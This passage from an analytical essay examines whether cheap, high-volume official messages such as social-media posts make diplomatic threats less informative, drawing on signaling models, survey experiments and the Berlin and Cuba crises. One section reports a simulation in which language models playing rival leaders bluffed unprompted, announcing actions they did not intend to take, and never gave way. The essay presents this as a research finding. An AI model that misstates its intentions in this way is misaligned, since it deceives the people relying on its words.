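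I don't think their construction works when the message costs very little. Suppose peace is worth 1 to a normal group, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 0.5, and being attacked while holding back is worth -1. A normal group then holds back only if it thinks the other side is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Suppose also that the peaceful message costs an alarmed sender 0.01, and that this sender thinks the other group is as likely to be bad as normal. To keep this sender from using the message, a normal receiver must hold back no more than 4 percent of the time after hearing it. But with so little chance of restraint, even a friendly sender does best to send the message and then attack, as stated in the proof. A receiver who works this out has no reason to hold back.

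In this example, the construction would need a cost of about 0.17 to work, which is closer to an ordinary costly signal. A tiny difference in cost might still help where the receiver already trusts the sender almost enough.

The underlying idea is sound that a message informs when some senders find it harder to send than others do. Drafting time never created such a difference between governments, but embarrassment might. A government that has promised its voters a war will find it somewhat awkward to give a speech about friendship, however quickly a machine writes it.

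### Threats that can backfire

So far Arden has had only two choices, to land or to stay home. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) show in *When Can Communication Be Informative?* that when the receiver has only two actions, talk's ability to inform depends on whether the two sides' preferences are aligned. With more actions this no longer holds in general, and talk can sometimes inform even when preferences are perfectly opposed.

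Real states have more than two options. In the fall of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. German voters heard nothing, no troops moved, and the wording was too vague for anyone to call it a bluff later. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

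Trager explains this by what Germany risked if Russia believed the hint. A frustrated Russia might have allied with France, which Germany had fought six years earlier. Germany hinted anyway, so Russia could infer that Austria mattered a great deal to Germany.

In Trager's model, a state that receives a threat can stand firm or back down, but it can also arm, look for allies or strike first. Only a government that cares a lot about the issue will risk provoking one of the last three responses, so its threat is informative even though it is free.

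He gives many examples of threatened states reacting this way. After Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged threats over Berlin in June 1961, Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American resources around the world, and Kennedy began to consider a nuclear first strike more seriously. In November 1941 the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor because it found the American threat credible.

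In Trager's numerical example, the rival initially sees a 14 percent chance that the sender would fight over the issue. The sender threatens 46 percent of the time. A threat raises the rival's estimate to 31 percent, and silence lowers it to zero. The rival never gives way after silence. After a threat, it gives way 66 percent of the time and otherwise prepares for war and attacks.

Threats work like this only when they are moderately dangerous to make. If the rival seldom reacts, every state makes threats, so they convey no information. If the rival is almost certain to react, a resolved state prefers to say nothing and attack by surprise. Trager suggests Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, as an example, since a warning would most likely have led Iraq to ready its air defenses rather than stop building the reactor. He calls some of the resulting conflicts "diplomatically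 avoidable wars" because the rival would have backed down if the attacker had threatened it first.

Trager also reports that communication makes war less likely. In one version of the example, the risk is 4 percent with talk and 14 percent without it. I can't reconcile this with his other numbers. If the sender threatens 46 percent of the time and the rival attacks after 34 percent of threats, war follows about 16 percent of the time, slightly more than 14. In the version with the 4 percent figure, the rival is a little more likely to give way, and the same multiplication gives about 17 percent. The 4 percent is close to the chance that both sides are willing to fight, which would leave out the wars that a frightened rival starts against a bluffer.

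If that is right, free words in this example are both informative and slightly dangerous. Michael Joseph's *A Little Bit of Cheap Talk Is a Dangerous Thing* (2021) also argues that states can communicate their intentions persuasively with words alone, and that this can raise the risk of war. A threat that convinces a rival can also frighten it into arming, although credible communication and peace are usually treated as the same goal.

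Trager's mechanism suggests how volume could make messages less informative. Germany's hint informed Russia because Russia might have changed its alliances in response. If Germany had sent such hints every day and Russia had ignored most of them, Germany could have sent them safely even if it cared little about Austria.

### A reputation for honesty

A government might also tell the truth today so that others will believe it later. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2003) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly over different issues. A state caught bluffing communicates less effectively for a while and is less likely to get what it wants, so it has a reason to protect its reputation for honesty.

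In the version of the fishing dispute where one Arden in five would land whatever it heard, a successful bluffing policy is worth 24 on average to an unresolved Belmar. But one time in five Arden lands, Belmar gives way, and everyone sees that Belmar was bluffing.

Belmar then loses the use of its threats in later crises. When it is resolved, a threat that Arden believes raises its expected payoff from 30 to 86. Belmar is resolved in three crises out of ten, so its credibility is worth about 17 per crisis. A one-in-five chance of losing that credibility outweighs the 24 only if the loss exceeds 120, so others would have to disbelieve Belmar for more than seven crises.

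Few pairs of states have seven crises in the lifetime of one government, and memories of a bluff may fade sooner. On these numbers a reputation can't keep Belmar fully honest by itself, though it could make bluffing rarer. It would work better between rivals that clash every year or that test each other's threats often. (A looser but more common version of the argument is that officials simply dislike catching themselves in public lies.)

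Trager accepts that reputation matters in diplomacy but doubts that it explains most of what private threats convey. He observes that officials considering whether to make a threat often worry less about the rival calling their bluff than about what will happen if it believes them. He also lists older suggestions by Jervis. One is that leaders may be reluctant to lie, either for moral reasons or because their country benefits from a world in which governments are mostly honest. Another is that a declaration of hostility can provoke a response that gives the sender a real reason to be hostile.

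### Threats in private

The audience-cost models imply that a leader who wants to be believed should make threats publicly, because only a public threat ties the leader's hands. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) adds a second home audience, which punishes the threatened leader for publicly giving way. A private threat may then be less credible than a public one but just as effective.

For example, Arden gains 40 by landing unopposed and loses 40 in a war. If Belmar warns it privately, Arden can drop the plan without penalty, so it stays home if it thinks the chance that Belmar will fight is above 50 percent. If Belmar warns it on television and Arden would lose 20 with its voters by backing down, it stays home only if it thinks that chance is above 75 percent. A public warning that convinces Arden the chance is 70 percent therefore fails to stop the landing, even though a private warning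 that convinces it the chance is only 60 percent would succeed.

Kurizaki's historical example is the Alaska Boundary Dispute, over the border between Alaska and Canada. As Trager reads the theory, private threats of this kind don't make the rival think a fight is more likely, but they don't destroy its belief in one either.

This suggests that posts can do harm that has little to do with noise. When a president threatens Arden on a social network, Arden's voters read the threat at the same moment as its ministers. Even if the threat were sincere, it would be harder to give in to than a private message from an ambassador. A government can send both, and an ambassador who knows which parts of the post are serious can explain them.

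### What happens when everyone threatens

Suppose Arden initially puts the chance that Belmar will fight at 20 percent, and resolved states threaten in 90 percent of crises. In 100 such crises, Belmar is resolved in 20, threatening in 18 of them and staying silent in 2. It is unresolved in the other 80.

If the unresolved Belmar threatens in 30 percent of its crises, it makes 24 empty threats on top of the 18 real ones. Arden should then put the chance of a fight at 18 in 42 after a threat and 2 in 58 after silence. If the unresolved Belmar threatens in 80 percent of its crises, it makes 64 empty threats, and the chance becomes 18 in 82 after a threat and 2 in 18 after silence.

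| How often an unresolved Belmar threatens | Chance of a fight after a threat | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

At the higher rate of bluffing, a threat barely changes Arden's initial estimate, and silence also becomes less informative. At the lower rate, Arden could safely assume that a quiet Belmar was unresolved, but at the higher rate a quiet Belmar is more than three times as likely to fight. If both kinds of Belmar threaten equally often, Arden learns nothing from either a threat or silence.

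In the earlier model, where cheaper messages left the share of bluffs unchanged, an unresolved Belmar threatened only to influence Arden, so it stopped when Arden stopped listening. A president who threatens Arden to please supporters at home has no such reason to stop. I think this is the most plausible way for free messages to produce a flood of empty threats.

Whether the flood of messages makes war more likely depends on how much Arden would lose in a war. The table varies that loss and keeps Arden's gain from landing unopposed at 40. War happens whenever Arden lands and Belmar is resolved.

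| Arden's loss in a war | Arden lands if it puts the chance of a fight below | Risk of war if an unresolved Belmar threatens 30% of the time | If it threatens 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 80 | 33% | 2% | 20% |
| 200 | 17% | 2% | 2% |

If Arden has little to lose, it lands whatever it hears, so the flood changes nothing. If it dreads war, even the weaker threats deter it, and the flood mainly lets Belmar bluff successfully 64 times instead of 24. Only an Arden between these extremes stops heeding threats because of the flood, and its risk of war rises tenfold.

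Sending more threats would do little to make up for Belmar's threats being weaker, because they aren't independent pieces of evidence. A leader who is bluffing on Monday is usually bluffing on Tuesday for the same reasons, so the tenth post adds almost nothing to the first. If the threats were independent, about ten at the higher rate of bluffing would move Arden as far as one at the lower rate.

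*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw 2023) models receivers who are unsure of both the facts and the sender's motives. A sender who wants to mislead them writes what an honest sender would have written if the facts had been different. Receivers who start with different suspicions can go on disagreeing after infinitely many messages, and letting them check the facts doesn't limit the problem. A policymaker worried about this might restrict the number of messages. No one can impose that limit on a foreign president, but a ministry could choose which of his channels to read.

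### Four routes to escalation

The most familiar danger is that Arden ignores a real warning. In the middle row of the table, this happens without anyone being foolish, because Arden is right that most threats are empty. The usual historical example is from 1950, when American officials discounted China's warning that it would enter the Korean War.

Arden may also act on an empty threat. In Trager's example, 69 percent of threats come from senders that would not fight over the issue. The rival attacks just as often after these bluffs as after sincere threats, so about seven in ten of the wars begin with a bluff. Kennedy similarly worried during the Cuban missile crisis that if he threatened to destroy the missiles in four days, the Soviets might threaten to act in three.

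Making more threats gives a government more chances to frighten its rival into moving first, but each threat becomes less frightening as the rival gets used to them. If one threat in a thousand caused the rival to move first, a government that made ten threats a year would cause this about once a century, and a government that made ten a day would cause it three or four times a year. The rate per threat would have to fall by a factor of 365 to cancel the extra volume.

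A third possibility is that Belmar, finding that Arden ignores its posts, does something Arden can't ignore, such as sending its squadron. This might be better than words, since the ships in the earlier example left a risk of war of only 6 percent, but that example treated them purely as an expense. Real ships can collide with other ships, and a state that has already paid to mobilize finds war more attractive than it did before. Schelling compared this kind of signaling to two climbers roped together, one of whom shows resolve by moving toward the edge, where he might slip.

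Finally, messages can stir up a public that then blocks a retreat. Kurizaki's argument applies to both governments here, because Arden's voters read Belmar's threats and Belmar's voters read Arden's replies. A week of insults could make it harder for both governments to back down, even if neither foreign ministry believed them.

### The case that volume does little harm

Some of these routes rule out others. Arden can't both ignore a post and panic over it, and a public that treats its president's threats as entertainment won't punish him for dropping them. If everyone thoroughly discounts cheap talk, only the ignored warning and the turn to riskier action remain. Warnings were also ignored when official messages were scarce, as when Germany dismissed a sincere Russian one in July 1914.

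The strongest argument that volume is mostly harmless is that receivers adjust to it. If Arden knows how often Belmar bluffs, it is not fooled on average. When Arden puts the chance of a fight at 22 percent after a threat, Belmar fights in 22 percent of those cases. Arden can also still watch Belmar's ships.

The numbers support this only in part. When Arden has little to lose in a war, its average payoff doesn't change, and in the middle row it falls by less than a quarter, from 20.8 to 16. When Arden dreads war, its payoff falls from 18.4 to 2.4 because it keeps leaving the bank to bluffers, yet its risk of war stays the same. War becomes likelier only in the middle row, where the biggest loser is a resolved Belmar, which used to keep the bank in nine crises out of ten and now has to fight for it every time. The receiver's loss is therefore a poor measure of how much the noise raises the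 risk of war.

Free channels also carry reassurance, not just threats. Cheap talk works best when interests overlap, as they do when two states would both rather avoid a war. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite a model by Baliga and Sjöström (2004) in which talk can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if states determined to arm whatever happens are very rare. A government whose missile has gone astray can now say so within minutes, whereas in 1962 a message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day.

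This seems right, but it depends on how many governments are planning to attack, because a government planning a surprise attack would also like its rival to relax. It also depends on who is watching. When Gyarmathy and Lukyanov allow some messages of reassurance to leak, one public success can lead to lasting peace or one public failure to lasting distrust, and their assumptions don't determine which will happen. They favor private back-channels unless the public can be counted on to rally around a success. Official posts are public, so publishing many more of them is a poor substitute for adding a second hotline.

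The discounting argument also assumes that Arden knows how often Belmar bluffs. When Belmar's leader is new or has just started posting, Arden has to guess. If the middle-row Arden thinks Belmar bluffs 30 percent of the time when the true figure is 80, it stays home too often and loses some fishing banks, but the risk of war stays at 2 percent. If it instead mistakes a Belmar that seldom bluffs for one that usually does, it lands every time, and the risk of war is 20 percent.

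## Experiments on how people read threats made in cheap channels

In the models, the probability that Arden believes Belmar is an input. Researchers can try to measure it by showing people a threat and asking whether the government behind it would carry it out. If researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the threat, a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the version they read.

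### The same threat as a tweet and as a press release

Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Cheap Tweets?*, asked whether a threat loses credibility when a leader posts it on social media instead of issuing it formally. In 2021 they invented a confrontation between the United States and Iran and wrote messages from President Biden, some made to look like posts on Twitter (now X) and others like White House statements. A sample of 977 members of the American public and, separately, foreign policy experts in the United States, India and Singapore read the messages and rated the credibility of the threat on a five-point scale.

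The public rated the press releases 3.30 on average and the tweets 3.22. The experts rated the press releases 3.10 and the tweets 3.11. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Harris and Lin-Greenberg also tested tweets with capital letters and many exclamation marks, and people rated those about the same.

A follow-up moved the imaginary conflict to 2026 and attributed the messages to either Biden or Trump, since either might have been president by then. Readers again rated tweets and official statements as almost equally credible. They found Trump's threats slightly more credible overall, but liberals found Biden's more credible and conservatives found Trump's more credible.

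Participants could also explain their ratings in their own words, and only about 2 percent mentioned the medium, according to MIT News' *In international relations, it's the message, not the medium*. Slightly more than half of those who read a tweet later identified it as a White House press release. About 73 percent thought tweets are produced the same way as formal statements.

Harris takes this confusion as a sign that people see tweets as one more way for a president to speak officially. It could also mean that many participants weren't reading closely, in which case the experiment would understate how much the channel matters. About half of the tweet readers noticed they were reading a tweet. If only they rated it lower, the gap among them would be twice the average, or 0.16 points instead of 0.08. That is still very small, and doubling the experts' gap of 0.01 gives only 0.02.

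The result seems solid for what it measures, and it fits the theory, in which drafting time doesn't make a threat credible. But both channels scored only between 3.1 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, barely above the middle. People only half believed the press releases, which limits how much less credible the tweets could seem.

The 73 percent figure may matter more than it seems to. In 2021, readers could reasonably assume that a team had drafted and checked a tweet from Biden. They have less reason to assume this about an account that posts 27 times a day. If the ratings depended on that assumption, they could fall once people stopped making it.

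Each participant judged one or two messages from a president with no history of broken threats inside the experiment, whereas a foreign ministry reads a stream of messages mixed with insults and jokes. In the last section's example, a flood of empty threats cut the chance of a fight after a threat from 43 to 22 percent, even though the wording and channel of each threat stayed the same. Harris and Lin-Greenberg's design can't detect this kind of lost credibility, because it would lower the ratings of a government's tweets and press releases together.

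Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives people a month of a leader's posts with one sincere threat among them and checks whether they can pick it out. A researcher could vary the number of posts to test the effect of volume, and could also vary how many earlier threats the leader had dropped. Some of the posts could be generated pictures like the one of Trump on the Iranian tanker.

### What an angry post does at home

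In the summer of 2022, 1,687 Pakistani social media users took part in an experiment that also used realistic tweets. The wording came from a group of serving Pakistani national security officials who had run official or semi-official accounts. Two years earlier, they had worked through an imaginary crisis with India, writing short press statements for the prime minister's office to release and threads for the prime minister to post himself.

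In the threads, the officials called the dead *jawans* ("young men") and treated retaliation as a matter of national honor. In the press statements, they described casualties more soberly and tended to discuss retaliation in terms of international law. Real messages from Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister from 2018 to 2022, show a modest difference in the same direction. Across 125 Twitter threads and press releases about India, emotional words made up 7.4 percent of the tweets and 6.2 percent of the press releases. Negative words accounted for most of the gap.

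Everyone in the 2022 experiment read that Indian missiles had killed five Pakistani soldiers and five civilians. They then read a reply from a prime minister of their own preferred party, which was randomly assigned to be a tweet or a press release, and escalatory or calming. The table shows the effect of an escalatory message compared with a calming one in the same channel. All answers ran from −1 to 1, and standard errors are in brackets. An effect less than about twice its standard error could easily be chance.

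| What people were willing to do, or remembered | Effect of escalating by press release | Effect of escalating by tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Support retaliatory strikes | 0.08 (0.04) | 0.22 (0.04) |
| Recall the number of casualties correctly | 0.07 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.04) |
| Listen to doubts from within the national security council | 0.07 (0.06) | −0.09 (0.06) |
| Join anti-India street protests | about 0 | 0.10 (0.06) |
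| Back anti-India militant groups | −0.08 (0.05) | about 0 |

The effect on support for strikes is the strongest. The tweet raised support by 0.14 more than the press release did, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. An effect of 0.22 is only about a tenth of the length of the scale, so the angry tweet shifted public opinion only slightly.

The finding about memory also holds up, although the effect is small. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong answers −1, so the escalatory tweet lowered the share of people who remembered the casualties by about 5 percentage points. People learned less from the tweets even though the tweets were shorter than the press releases.

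The other results are weak. The effect on willingness to protest and both effects on listening to the council's doubts are less than two standard errors from zero, although the difference between the latter two is borderline significant. Participants who read a tweet found the prime minister more aggressive. They also thought war slightly less likely, but that difference is only about one standard error, so it deserves no weight.

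The channel and the wording changed together, so it is unclear which of them raised support for strikes. If leaders write more angrily whenever they post, the combined effect is the relevant one when a government moves from communiqués to social media. But the results don't show whether a ministry could post a dry communiqué on X without angering the public. Harris and Lin-Greenberg's test of capital letters doesn't help much here, because writing in capitals is different from writing about dead young men and the nation's honor, and they measured credibility, not anger.

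The participants also read messages only from leaders of their own party, which makes them easy to rally. They were social media users in a country where estimates of Twitter use range from 5 to 17 percent of people. But newspapers and television repeat what leaders post. In 2019, Khan used social media to call for a nationwide "Kashmir Hour," and crowds turned out across the country.

### How a post can rouse one public without convincing another

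Both results can be right, because Harris and Lin-Greenberg asked people whether a threat was believable, while the Pakistani participants said what they wanted their own government to do. A post could easily raise support in Lahore for strikes even if an analyst in Singapore rated it no more credible than a press release.

These findings are still in some tension. If a post makes voters want a fight, the leader should find it harder to retreat, and foreign governments should believe the post more. Harris and Lin-Greenberg found no such increase in belief, though their tweets may not have been rousing enough to produce one. Their results may also depend on who rated the threats. The 977 Americans were judging their own president as a home audience. The experts in India and Singapore were outsiders, but the threats weren't directed at them. The people whose belief matters most in such a crisis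 are officials in Tehran, who don't take part in these surveys.

Other work suggests that people in a threatened country do recognize that the foreign leader would face disapproval at home for backing down. In an experiment, 1,404 Americans correctly expected this disapproval, and they expected about as much of it in a dictatorship as in a democracy.

Chubb (2026) argues in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* that vivid outbursts of public anger draw foreigners' attention to a threat they might otherwise overlook. The state then manages the anger in plain view, which assures the rival that the threat is conditional. The rival must believe this as well as notice the threat. Arden has no reason to stay off the fishing bank if it thinks public anger will push Belmar into war either way.

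Belmar's signal has no effect if Arden doesn't notice the anger. In the earlier bluffing example with free messages, raising the cost of backing down from 50 to 60 lowers the risk of war from 20 percent to just under 19 percent, but only if Arden knows about the change. Otherwise, Arden keeps believing one threat in three and the risk stays at 20 percent.

In that example, Belmar could not survive a war, so no plausible amount of anger would push it into one. The president who swore an oath on television expected to lose only 5 by fighting, so any penalty above 5 for backing down was enough to make fighting the better choice. A small effect on public opinion matters most when a leader is already nearly indifferent between fighting and backing down.

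In the 2019 Balakot crisis, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan largely kept explicit threats off their personal social media accounts. If leaders often switch to formal channels when they are serious, a rival could learn to take a communiqué more seriously than a tweet. Participants in an experiment who see one message from one leader cannot learn this pattern.

### What people charge a leader for backing down

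The penalty for an empty threat is the most heavily tested part of the theory. It is hard to observe in historical cases because leaders who expect punishment will tend not to bluff. In 2007, Michael Tomz got around this problem with an experiment. Some Americans read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others read about one who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. The president who had made the threat got lower approval, even though the outcome was the same.

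Researchers have since repeated the experiment on about 14,000 people in seven democracies.

| Country | Loss of approval for making an empty threat |
|---|---|
| Germany | 0.91 |
| Brazil | 0.87 |
| Israel | 0.75 |
| Japan | 0.65 |
| United States | 0.64 |
| Nigeria | 0.52 |
| India | 0.29 |
| All seven | 0.66 |

People in every country punished the empty threat, and these effects are unlikely to be due to chance. The new American penalty is less than half the 1.36 found in the original American experiment, which had 451 participants. The original estimate may have been too high, as early estimates from small samples often are, and Americans may also have changed. The penalty was smallest in India, which weakens the hope that audience costs will make threats between India and Pakistan easier to read.

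A penalty for backing down ties a leader's hands only if it is worse for the leader than carrying out the threat. Most of these experiments compare backing down with never having made a threat. They show that a bluff is embarrassing, but not that a leader would rather fight than back down. Tang's 2026 meta-analysis, which Sawada and colleagues cite when discussing whether audience costs are large enough to tie leaders' hands, can't fill this gap because it pools historical cases rather than experiments.

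An experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) comes closer, and it uses social media. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, cite it as evidence that the public punishes leaders more for dropping explicit threats than vague ones. In the experiment, 1,001 American adults read tweets from a fictional President Smith about an imminent North Korean chemical attack. Smith only announced the intelligence in one version, promised an overwhelming response with all military options on the table in another, and threatened to use the nuclear arsenal in a third. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith responded with either conventional or nuclear weapons.

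When Smith made only the vague threat and then used conventional weapons, his approval was no different than if he had made no threat. It was clearly lower when he explicitly threatened nuclear use and then held back. So a tweet can create an audience cost if it commits the president to something definite.

People understood what Smith was implying with the vague threat, but they didn't hold him to it. In a small follow-up with 151 people, those who read the vague threat and those who read the explicit one thought nuclear use about equally likely.

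However, people who had read the vague threat disapproved far more of Smith for using nuclear weapons than for not using them. Whether a threat ties a leader's hands depends on this comparison, and here a president who cared only about approval would have done better to back down. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, though, and voters would presumably be less appalled by a naval skirmish over a fishing bank.

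### Ways out of a threat

Experiments have also found several ways for a leader to avoid the penalty for backing down. An article on Good Authority, a political science website, describes an experiment in which the president threatens force, then backs down because of new intelligence. Both Democrats and Republicans found the excuse believable and thought a president who used new intelligence was more competent.

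The researchers compared this with Trump's June 2019 tweets explaining why he had called off a strike on Iran. They thought another such tweet could help him escape punishment for dropping his next threat. Social media may well have made this punishment easier to avoid. Leaders used to need a press conference or an interview to explain a retreat, and by then their opponents had usually explained it first. Now a leader can send supporters the excuse from the same account as the threat, a few minutes later.

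Leaders can also do less than they threatened. Lin-Greenberg (2019) found that a president who threatens a full intervention and then settles for air strikes or sanctions loses less approval than one who does nothing. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which the public accepted even a minor cyberattack as making good on a threat of force. A cyberattack suits a leader who wants to look firm without doing much, since voters can't easily check what it did.

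Both escapes depend on voters hearing the leader's version of events first and believing it. The fragmented media that Morse and Pratt describe would make that easier, at least among a leader's own supporters.

Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, ran survey experiments on 5,375 Chinese adults and found that citizens of an autocracy also disapprove of a government that makes empty threats. Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, so it is less clear how their disapproval hurts those leaders.

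### What the threat says and who is making it

If the channel matters so little, the wording may matter more. A conjoint experiment published in 2024 tested this. Participants read descriptions in which several features varied at random at the same time, which let researchers separate the effect of each one. The features included how specific the threat was, how severe it was, whether the leader made it in public or in private, and what reason the leader gave.

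People found precise threats more credible, and found threats less credible when the leader justified them by the need to protect the country's reputation. There was hardly any evidence that making a threat in public instead of in private changed how credible it seemed. This last result is unexpected under the simple version of audience-cost theory, in which threats are credible because they are public, but not under Trager's model, in which private threats can also convey information.

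The result about reputation makes sense if people notice what a leader leaves out. If Belmar's president says the country must fight for the bank to protect its reputation, Arden's leaders may infer that the bank itself isn't worth a war to Belmar.

The result about precision fits with the one about President Smith. Voters can check whether a leader carried out an explicit threat, so the leader loses more support by dropping it, and observers seem to find it more credible. An explicit threat also takes no more effort to write than a vague one, since a language model will add a date, a time and a target on request.

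The conjoint experiment measured people's reactions to threats with no history, so it does not show how they respond to repeated precise threats. If a leader keeps setting deadlines and letting them pass, people may come to read a date in a post as mere emphasis.

In another conjoint experiment, ordinary citizens judged which of two countries was more likely to stand firm in a dispute. They relied heavily on each country's military strength, stakes and past behavior, as well as its signals in the crisis. They also saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies. If officials judge rivals in a similar way, a large volume of posts does the most harm when there is little other evidence, for instance when a leader is new or the value of what is in dispute is hard to guess.

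A hostile post can also backfire even when readers never consider whether it is a bluff. Mattingly and Sundquist (2022) tested messages by Chinese diplomats on Indian participants soon after Indian and Chinese soldiers had killed each other on the border. Friendly messages about aid still improved people's view of China, but messages in the combative style known as "wolf warrior" diplomacy did not. The experiment measured how much people liked China, not whether they believed its threats, and a government might accept being disliked if it were also feared. But opinion in the threatened country matters for the reason Kurizaki gives, since an Indian government finds it harder to give way to a China that its voters resent.

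### Threats that a machine would carry out

In all these experiments the leader can still drop the threat when the moment comes. Schwartz and Horowitz study threats that take away some of this freedom. A government could hand nuclear launch decisions to an automated system and announce what would trigger it, so that the leader could no longer quietly decide against launching. Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats on British members of Parliament and the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. They found that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible and make people more willing to give way. Sawada and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Schwartz and Horowitz as evidence that people regard such systems as a commitment device.

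Software can make a threat more believable if it would carry the threat out, because the leader can then no longer back down. If the software only writes the threat, the leader is as free to back down as before.

The survey participants knew what kind of system they faced, but a real rival would have to rely on the government's claims. A post announcing that Belmar's missiles will launch automatically is cheap talk like any other, and Arden can't inspect the code or find out whether the president has kept an off switch. Belmar would have to demonstrate the system somehow, which would probably be expensive and reveal how it works. If the system were real, a faulty sensor could start the war it was meant to prevent, and this risk is a large part of why the threat frightens people. Schwartz and Horowitz see their results as a reason to worry about automated launch systems, not as a recommendation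 to build them.

### Language models as rival leaders

Some researchers now simulate whole crises with language models in place of people. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do. This let Payne compare words with actions directly, which historians can do only when they have both sides' archives.

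The models bluffed without prompting, announcing intentions they did not plan to carry out. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides' statements were highly credible, the conflict sped up instead of calming down. No model ever chose to give way, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

The result about credibility fits Trager's argument that a believed threat can provoke a rival, and it suggests that noise might even slow some crises down.

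Payne's simulation is weak evidence about governments. A model that retreats in a game faces no voters, allies or generals afterward, and it has no cities to lose. The consequences that make signals informative are missing or exist only as text in the prompt. The models also learned from a great deal of writing about strategy, including Schelling and his critics, so when they behave as theorists describe, they may be imitating that writing. And they kept escalating where real leaders have often stopped. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in October 1962, but none of the models did.

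## Archives and datasets: words and actions in past crises

Kennedy and Khrushchev had far more at stake than survey participants when they read each other's threats, and their staffs recorded much of how the two leaders interpreted them. Both sides' archives have since released thousands of these papers, so historians can compare what one side sent with what the other believed. The confrontations over Berlin and Cuba are the two best-documented cases.

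### Khrushchev's Berlin deadlines

In 1958 American, British and French troops still held the western half of Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany. More than a hundred thousand East Germans a year were leaving for the West, most of them through Berlin. On November 27 Khrushchev gave the three powers six months to withdraw their troops and let West Berlin become a "free city." If they refused, he said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes that supplied the garrisons. The Western powers would then have to negotiate with a government they did not recognize or push a convoy past its guards.

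Khrushchev began to soften almost at once. His deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, played down the deadline on a visit to Washington in January 1959, and by March Khrushchev was saying the date could slip. The deadline passed during a foreign ministers' conference in Geneva. After meeting President Eisenhower at Camp David in September, Khrushchev dropped the time limit. In June 1961 he revived it in Vienna, telling Kennedy he would sign the treaty by the end of the year. In October he withdrew that deadline too.

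Khrushchev never signed the peace treaty he had threatened to sign with East Germany. Instead, on the night of August 12, 1961, East German forces closed the border around West Berlin and soon began building a wall. No Soviet ultimatum had mentioned a wall, and the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, had told reporters in June that nobody intended to build one. An American official who followed only the threats would have prepared for a treaty rather than a border closure.

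Khrushchev's deadlines still won him the Geneva conference, a tour of the United States and a summit in Paris, which collapsed in 1960 after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Washington also kept taking them seriously. After the Vienna summit, Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defense and for authority to call up reservists. He was new to office, and Khrushchev could have carried out the threat just by signing a treaty. Kennedy resembled the Arden that dreads war, which heeds even weak threats because it would lose so much if one were real.

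### What changed the White House's mind

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, measured how much the White House's view of Soviet resolve depended on Soviet actions, public statements and private statements. They collected more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis, which they date from 1958 to 1963. The documents include records of private and public Soviet statements and the White House's own assessments. That was too many to code consistently by hand, so Katagiri and Min digitized them and used statistical learning, in which software classifies each text by patterns in its words.

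Actions influenced the White House more than public or private statements did. Private statements influenced it more than public ones, which were also noisier.

Katagiri and Min found private statements more credible than public ones, the opposite of what the simple version of audience-cost theory predicts. They attribute this to the number of messages that officials have to sort through. A private message is also more precise. Khrushchev's speeches had to satisfy his party, the East Germans and the Chinese as well, so a threat in one of them might not have been meant mainly for Washington. An ambassador who heard the same threat in a private meeting could ask what it meant.

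The noise could also have distorted the measurement. If half the variation in a measured series comes from classification errors, a simple regression will give half the true effect. Public speeches are probably harder for software to classify than diplomatic cables, so some of the gap between public and private words may come from classification errors. But officials reading the same speeches probably had some of the same difficulty.

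The study covers one crisis and one receiver. The Soviet Union held no competitive elections, so a proponent of democratic audience costs could argue that Washington was bound to discount its public threats. A study of how Moscow read American speeches might rank the channels differently.

### Cuba: a late warning and two letters

On September 4, 1962, Kennedy publicly warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) traces this warning to pressure at home. A Republican senator, Kenneth Keating, had publicized rumors of missiles, and most Americans already wanted tougher action against Cuba. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said the administration issued the warning for domestic reasons and did not believe the Soviets would do anything so crazy. Khrushchev had decided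 to send the missiles months earlier, and some were already on their way.

On October 16, 1962, after an American spy plane had photographed the missile sites in Cuba, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that he didn't care about the missiles. He thought doing nothing would increase the risks now that he had said the United States would not accept them. Defense Secretary McNamara said the administration had promised only to act, and could do so with surveillance, a blockade and a further warning.

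Khrushchev had not thought much about what a public warning would do to Kennedy. His foreign minister, Gromyko, had told him that missiles in Cuba would cause a "political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead without consulting any experts on the country. He expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any evidence of the missiles until after the November elections, by which time they would be ready to fire.

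Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announced the blockade on television on October 22, 1962. On the evening of October 26, he received a long private letter from Khrushchev suggesting that the Soviet weapons could leave if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell which offer stood, and some wondered whether Khrushchev was still in control.

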